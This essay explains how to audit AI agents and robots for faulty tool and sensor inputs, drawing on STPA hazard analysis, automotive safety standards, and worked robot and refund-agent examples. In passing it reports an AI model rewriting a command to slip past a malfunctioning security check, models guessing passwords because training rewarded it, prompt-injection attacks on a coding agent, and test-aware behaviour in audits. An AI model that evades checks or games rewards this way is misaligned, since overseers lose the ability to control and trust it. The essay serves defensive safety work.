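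AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. In its October account of the incident, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic has added an exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release alignment tests. Its earlier tests had never combined such an exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

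## What an audit below the model should examine

An alignment audit systematically examines whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. Published audits of language models put the model in thousands of situations, but they are seldom designed to measure what it does when a tool returns something false. Engineers who design brakes and aircraft controls have looked for such faults for decades. Auditors of AI agents can borrow much of their method, although it was not designed for a controller that learned its behaviour from data.

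### What current audits cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes such an audit. Investigator models ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. They could write the system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results. In some sessions the model used real tools on isolated computers, through a graphical desktop or a harness such as Claude Code. A judge model scored the sessions on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

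The audit therefore varies tools and harnesses, but its scores don't isolate interface faults. One score, "input hallucination", measures whether a model misrepresents what a tool returned, so an agent that accurately repeats a false search result would pass. Another score, for false claims that a task is complete, could flag an agent that deleted invoices after a false "success" message about the backup, but it couldn't distinguish that agent from one that lied about the backup. Anthropic also lists seven possible blind spots, including very long sessions and impossible tasks. The list omits faulty tools, though it isn't meant to be complete.

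Anthropic mostly tested the model rather than the products built on it, and the results can differ greatly. Fable 5.1 passes some sensitive requests to older models. In this setup, it scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone because the older models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one test, attackers hid instructions in material that a coding agent would read. They succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but the older Claude Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

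Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use of Fable 5.1 caught the model reacting badly to real interface faults. When a malfunctioning security check blocked its version-control commands, the model rewrote one so that the check wouldn't recognise it, but another safeguard stopped the command. Attempts to get around broken checks occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure doesn't show how often the model does this when a check breaks, because most completions involve no broken check. To measure that rate, an audit would have to break the check on purpose.

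The tools for such a test largely exist. Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source auditing tool, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs' Inspect Petri, a version developed with AISI's red team, includes more than 170 ready-made scenarios. Anthropic's diagram of the process shows that the auditor can simulate a tool's result, so a tester could already return a false or outdated value. The tester would also need a record of what was true and a way to score the model's response.

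Audits grow after incidents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) indicates in its contents list that the card for Mythos 5.2 has sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and harmful software packages, all of which featured in the 2026 security tests. But waiting for incidents is a slow way to find faults. Other laboratories may already inject tool faults without publishing the results.

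### How safety engineers look for false beliefs

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method behind the earlier example of a spacecraft that disabled its thrusters in mid-air. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then map the controllers, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes can be people, teams, programs or language-model agents. Next, they identify how each controller could cause a hazard. It might omit a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time, or stop one too early or too late. Finally, they work backwards to find out why each might happen.

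The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates the last step with a controller that brakes an aircraft's wheels after landing. The controller might fail to brake because its software still registers the aircraft as airborne. The analyst writes down the true state (the aircraft is rolling along the runway), the information received (no touchdown signal) and how the two could differ. A switch might fail, but the two could also differ when no part is broken, because the wheels slide on a wet runway and turn too slowly or because a filter delays the speed signal.

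Sometimes the system has no sensor for the fact that matters. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot without a sense of smell, which can't detect spoiled milk before serving it. The handbook also covers commands that never arrive, commands that an actuator carries out wrongly, and actuators that move without any command.

The handbook requires analysts to describe an unsafe command by the actual conditions and leave the controller's beliefs for the next step. For a robot, they would write "drives forward when a person is in the aisle", not "drives forward when it wrongly believes the aisle is clear". The second version would exclude a robot that detects the person and drives on anyway, so analysts would miss a bad objective.

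*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that every AI in a system might operate exactly as trained and still lead to a hazard. The software around a model can also work as designed and lead to a hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool that performs safety analysis. The hazards included an unlogged model call and two documents silently attributed to different model versions.

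#### From hazards to enforceable rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In one example, a user books a sensitive medical appointment, and the agent moves a work meeting and reveals the reason to coworkers by email. The paper derives rules from such losses for a program outside the model to enforce. One rule blocks private data from the email tool, and another requires an email to every attendee after each change. If it isn't clear whether private details belong in an email, the user has to confirm.

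Doshi and colleagues then used a formal model to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search found leaks without the rules and none with them. This check is stronger than testing examples, but it depends on the labels that tools attach to their data. If the calendar tool labels the appointment "public", the enforcement program will let it through. A rule that requires an email also fails if the email tool returns "sent" without sending anything. They had not yet built the enforcement program for real agents.

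STPA gives no probabilities and can't show that a list of hazards is complete. A learned model also has no written control rule that analysts can inspect for flaws, so they need to run experiments.

### Four standards from the car industry

Carmakers have separate standards for parts that malfunction and parts that work as designed but aren't good enough. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Higher ratings require stricter development and testing, and the standard recommends test methods such as fault injection. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when fog obscures a working camera's view, as well as foreseeable misuse.

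ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components in road vehicles and the data used to train them. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that an autonomous product is acceptably safe.

| Standard | What developers must do | What it leaves out for agents |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Find dangerous malfunctions and show that the system prevents or controls them | A tool that works as designed but returns outdated facts |
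| ISO 21448 | Find conditions in which working sensors and algorithms fall short | Open-ended tasks with no defined operating conditions |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI components and gather evidence that they meet them | Prompts, tool calls and harnesses |
| UL 4600 | Argue that the whole product is safe and keep the argument up to date | A specific test or pass mark for false tool returns |

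A digital agent depends on its tools much as a robot depends on its sensors, and engineers could examine those tools in a similar way. Yang and colleagues count safety certification and auditable hardware among the requirements that have no counterpart in the governance of digital AI. ISO 26262 would not cover an agent that deletes the only copy of an archive, because it defines harm as injury or damage to people's health. A warehouse robot would come under separate standards for driverless industrial trucks.

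### An audit in eight steps

An audit of the interface layer can combine these methods with the fault tests that researchers have run on robots and language-model agents:

1. List every channel. Include sensors, tools, the system prompt, stored memories, conversation summaries and clocks, as well as every route by which an output becomes an action.
2. Write down what the model and its designers assume about each channel, such as how old a reading can be or what an empty result means.
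3. Check those assumptions in the environment where the system will run.
4. Inject loud, silent, stale and missing data into one channel at a time, then into combinations that share a cause or look dangerous.
5. Measure harm as well as success, and run the same tasks without faults for comparison.
6. Test whether the system notices each fault and has a safe way to stop.
7. Record both what the model received and what was true.
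8. Repeat the affected tests after any change to the interface.

The third step can find a fault, such as the open network connection in the 2026 security tests, before anyone runs the model. The later steps are still necessary because checking the connection would not have shown how Claude would respond to evidence that the network was real.

Auditors should also examine the channels used in training. Some of the simulated computers that Anthropic used to train Mythos 5.1 showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and the scoring rewarded runs in which it guessed one. In a later test on other simulated computers, every Claude model tried to guess a password in every run. Anthropic then audited all its training environments of this type. It found that about half rewarded hacking or left an opening for it, and withdrew those until it could improve them.

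The last step matters even when a change looks minor. The security company Gray Swan found that some of its earlier tests of Claude "without thinking" had used thinking, because a default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed and the test software had not set the option explicitly. A new model can also invalidate an old result. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists as a hazard safeguards that no longer match a model's capabilities, and proposes that the system detect the mismatch and restrict the model.

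### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries boxes between shelves at 1.5 metres per second. A camera detects people, wheel sensors measure speed, and a stored map shows the aisles. The warehouse software supplies each box's weight, which the robot uses to calculate its braking distance. A person can also stop the robot by radio.

The designers assume that camera images are never more than 0.1 seconds old and that the weights are correct. The auditors weigh a sample of boxes and find that some suppliers enter the weight of the product without its packaging. No test of the robot's sensors would reveal this silent fault. The camera and the radio receiver also share a power supply, so one electrical fault could disable both person detection and the remote stop.

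Suppose a person steps out 2 metres ahead just as the camera freezes. The robot normally starts braking after 0.1 seconds, but takes another 0.3 seconds to recognise that the image is frozen. It brakes at 1 m/s² with a normal load and 0.7 m/s² with an overweight one.

| Condition | Distance needed to stop | Hits the person? |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1.3 m | No |
| Frozen camera | 1.7 m | No |
| Overweight load | 1.8 m | No |
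| Both faults | 2.2 m | Yes, at about 0.5 m/s |

The robot passes both single-fault tests and fails the combined one. Auditors would run such trials with a dummy and record the distance, the contact force and any boxes that fell. They would also record whether the robot delivered its load, because a robot that stops at every shadow would avoid collisions but be useless.

To test for missing data, the auditors could disconnect the camera. To test for stale data, they could move a shelf and then load last month's map. In each case they would check whether the robot slows down, warns someone and stops where it can't block an exit. Stopping may be safe in an empty aisle, but it isn't while the robot is holding a heavy box above someone's head. The robot also needs a rule for restarting, because a camera that recovers for one frame could fail again in the next.

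For each trial, the log would hold the image that reached the model, the time the camera took it and the command that reached the motors. A separate ceiling camera could record where the dummy was. If the robot hits the dummy with a frozen image, the auditors repeat the trial with a working camera. If the robot still hits the dummy, fixing the camera won't be enough.

### An agent that issues refunds

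In another invented example, an online shop's agent reads complaints, looks up orders, applies a refund policy and pays customers through a card service. Its channels include the order database, refund history, policy file and payment tool. The harness also summarises long conversations, and a summary could cause errors by omitting an earlier promise or refusal.

The designers assume that order records are less than a minute old, but the auditors compare timestamps and find delays of up to 40 minutes during sales. They also find that the refund-history tool returns an empty list when it times out, just as it does for a customer who has never had a refund. The shop should fix this before testing the model, because no model, however well it reasons, could tell from the list alone which had happened.

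The auditors then inject faults into a copy of the shop's systems.

| Fault | What the agent receives | What is true | Acceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | "Order service unavailable" | The parcel arrived | Wait or refer the case to a person |
| Silent | An order total of $480 | The customer paid $48 | Compare the total with the card charge |
| Stale | No refund as of yesterday | An employee refunded the order this morning | Check the current payment record |
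| Missing | The first page of a refund history | The second page shows a refund for this order | Request the second page or refer the case |
| Unclear action | A timeout after sending a refund | The refund went through | Check its status before trying again |

The number of completed cases is a poor measure on its own, so the auditors also need to count the money paid in error, duplicate refunds and customers wrongly refused. To judge whether the agent noticed a conflict, they should check what it does as well as what it writes, because it may mention the conflict in its reasoning and still pay $480.

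For this agent, stopping safely usually means passing the case to a person with a note of what the agent could not confirm. That works only if enough people are available. If the agent referred 4% of 5,000 daily requests, staff would have 200 cases, which would take 20 hours at six minutes each. During a complete outage, all 5,000 would take 500 hours, so the shop would need another plan, such as telling customers that refunds will be late.

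The harness can also block any refund larger than the customer's payment, even if the agent misses a false total. It should get the original charge from the card service. If it used the same order database as the agent, a false total there would make both the refund and the limit wrong.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the agent handles 300 stale records without a wrong payment. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

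p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates the bound, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The 1% bound applies only when a record is stale in the way the auditors tested. If one in 1,000 of the shop's 20,000 monthly refunds involves such a record, the bound allows 0.2 wrong payments a month from this fault. If a sale makes half the records stale, the bound allows 100. The shop therefore has to measure how often the fault occurs as well as how the agent responds.

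Repeating a few scenarios provides less evidence than running the same number of different ones. If the auditors run each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the agent always acts the same way within a scenario, they have only 30 independent results and an upper bound of 9.5%. The 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered without a successful attack would give a bound of about 0.8% if they were independent. But the test had only 40 scenarios, so in the worst case the bound would be above 7%. The requests that reached Fable 5.1 may also have differed from those that went to the older model.

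### Objections to a wider audit

Testing time is a serious problem for robots. With 12 channels and four types of fault on each, there are 48 single faults, and testing each one 300 times would take 14,400 runs. That is about three and a half times the number of sessions in Anthropic's audit. It is feasible for simulated tools, but on a real robot, at two minutes per run, it would take 480 hours. Sinha and colleagues add that testing safety in the real world is itself unsafe, and recommend combining large offline tests with a limited number of real ones. Auditors could use simulation to find the most dangerous faults and test only those on the real robot, although the earlier arm experiments show that a simulator may rank them wrongly.

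Nobody can test every combination of faults. The same 12 channels allow 1,056 pairs of faults on different channels and 14,080 sets of three. STPA can reduce the number of tests by identifying combinations that could lead to a serious loss. Auditors can also put several faults into one run, so that a small number of runs includes every pair, but one fault may then hide another. If a robot stops because its camera is dead, auditors won't learn how it handles a wrong map. For the remaining combinations, designers have to rely on limits that work whatever the cause, such as a lower speed near people.

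A third problem is that test faults may not resemble real ones. Anthropic warns that models may act more cautiously when they recognise a test, and this might include checking their tools more carefully than usual. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts received a score meant to show that awareness of a test had shaped a choice. Anthropic said little about how awareness changed those choices, so outsiders can't correct for its effect.

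Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave a Petri auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to make its tests more realistic. This raised their measure of how closely audits resemble real use from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly, so less realistic tests aren't always misleading. For interface faults, auditors can also replay tool returns from real incidents instead of guessing what a natural fault looks like.

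Companies could use such audits to shift blame from the model to a tool. Anthropic's first diagnosis of the 2026 incidents, for example, understated the models' part. But the company that builds an agent usually chooses its harness and tools as well, so an interface fault doesn't clear it of responsibility. An audit report can name everyone who could have prevented each failure. Auditors should also show how the model behaved with true inputs, so that a company can't blame a tool for what the model would have done anyway.

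Much of this work overlaps with ordinary quality assurance. Software engineers already check whether a payment tool returns the right error, and auditors should reuse their results. But engineers don't normally test what a learned model will do with a believable wrong answer. The personal assistant that turned error messages into a news story had thousands of automated tests. The extra work is mainly in the fourth, fifth and sixth steps, where someone watches how the model behaves after a check has failed.

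### Who can see the logs

After a wrong refund, the evidence may be spread across several companies. The AI company may have the text that reached the model, the shop has the order records, and the card service has a record of whether the payment went through. The tool's supplier may be the only one able to see why a record was stale. An investigator needs all of this evidence to compare what the agent received with what was true, so the companies should agree on access before they deploy the agent. They also need a shared label for each request and synchronised clocks to match their records.

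A useful log would include the raw tool return, the text the harness passed on, the model's output, the action that took effect, and the version of each component. Customers' messages contain personal information, so investigators should see only the cases they need. Outside reviewers often have much less information. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of several companies' system cards, but it assesses the documents, not the models.

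Reporting rules mostly depend on the harm done. US employers must report a worker's death to the workplace safety regulator within eight hours, and a hospital admission within 24. These rules would cover a serious injury caused by the warehouse robot, whether or not its camera was faulty. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. It can also demand more detailed records, as it did from Tesla.

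California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition focuses on catastrophic harm and on deaths or injuries from a loss of control, so a shop's duplicate refunds would not qualify.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on logs. It requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Suppliers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The refund agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, and the robot might count only if its AI were a safety component.

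These rules would not cover most near misses, such as a stale record that an employee noticed before the agent paid. Aviation has a separate channel for such cases, run by NASA, which since 1976 has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others about problems that may not have caused an accident. A similar scheme for AI agents could collect reports of silent faults from many companies, but only of faults that someone had noticed.

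Companies also need to keep logs long enough for an audit to trace how a fault began. The personal assistant's longest silent failure lasted 60 days, so a company that deleted its records of tool outputs after 30 days would have lost the evidence from the start of a fault like that.
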